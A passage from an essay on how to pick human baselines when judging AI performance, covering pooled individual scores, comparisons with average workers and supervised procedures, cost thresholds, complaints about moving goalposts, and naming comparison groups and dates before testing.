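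A cheaper method is to test people alone and then group them on paper. Forty people can form 658,008 different groups of five, and the average combined score of these groups shows what teams would reach if they always adopted the correct answer when a member had it. The groups overlap, so they contain no more information than the 40 people did, and the method can't measure process loss or ideas that only emerge in conversation. Testing a few real teams can then show how far teams fall short of the combined score. The shortfall may be very small if the answers are demonstrable, as in the Neuchâtel groups.

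### The average worker

An economist might object that claims about jobs should compare AI with the average worker, because employers hire the people they can get, not the best expert in the world.

A claim that an AI can do a particular worker's tasks does not require a human baseline at the 90th percentile, which would needlessly delay the conclusion that the AI is capable enough. For example, an accounting firm that wants to automate its invoices does not need software that beats the country's best accountant.

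But someone usually checks the average worker's work. At a hypothetical insurance company, handlers make mistakes in 6% of claims, and supervisors catch enough of these that only 2% of customers receive a wrong decision. An AI that makes mistakes in 4% of claims is more accurate than the average handler. If the company replaces the handlers and keeps the supervisors, customers will probably receive fewer wrong decisions. If it dismisses the supervisors too, the share of wrong decisions will rise from 2% to 4%. The company should therefore compare the AI with the average handler when deciding whether to replace only the handlers, and with its whole procedure when deciding whether to replace the supervisors too.

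An average can also mislead when a few people produce most of the value. If one of a company's 50 research chemists discovers a successful drug, an AI that matches the average chemist on routine tasks might never find one. To claim that the AI could do the company's research, its developer would have to compare the AI's discoveries over several years with those of the chemists, including the best one.

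An economic comparison should also include cost. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, a system would count even if it cost $500 to do work that a professional does for $100, and few employers would switch at that price unless the system was much faster or better. Allowing five times the human cost makes more sense in Anthropic's threshold, because a company racing to improve its models might pay that much for research that never stops, and safeguards have to be ready before the price falls.

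### Moving the goalposts

Developers complain that critics raise the standard after each success, so no system could ever meet it. When AI beats one expert, critics ask for a comparison with a team, and when it beats the team, they ask for one with an institution.

The complaint about moving the goalposts is fair when critics raise the standard for the same claim, but not when the developer has made a bigger one. Someone who predicted that AI would never beat a professional at a certain task can't later say that "professional" meant a team of five. If a model matches a single professional on GDPval, that result supports the claim in the first row of the table, and a later comparison with a team doesn't change that. If the developer then claims that the model can replace a department, it is fair to ask for a comparison with a department.

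Changing the comparison group does not always favour people. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* objected that ForecastBench compared one model's forecast with the median of a crowd of superforecasters, which strengthened the human side. In speech recognition, after Microsoft announced parity, IBM measured human performance more carefully and found a baseline that was harder to beat. Microsoft matched it ten months after its original announcement.

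Developers and critics can avoid most of these arguments by naming the comparison group before the test. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an automated method for testing its safeguards that would match the pooled findings of hundreds of outside participants, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reported reaching that goal in October. Anthropic judged its own result, but it could not switch to comparing the method with a typical participant after seeing the scores. Critics could likewise write down beforehand which result would change their minds.

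Setting a date for the human baseline also protects both sides. Genewein and colleagues limit their experts to 2010 technology, OpenAI uses a 2024 baseline, and the Forecasting Research Institute uses a 2025 baseline. Dated baselines can't show whether people with today's AI tools would beat the AI working alone, so an employer choosing between the two would also need a current human baseline.

Developers can also report several human scores from the same test. In the invented test of 20 problems, the developer could publish the average expert's score, the best expert's, the team's and the combined score. Readers could then pick the one that fits their question, and critics could not later draw a stronger comparison from the same data. If the next model solved 13 problems, readers could see that it beat the team's 12 but not the combined score of 15, without reopening the argument about which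 comparison counts.
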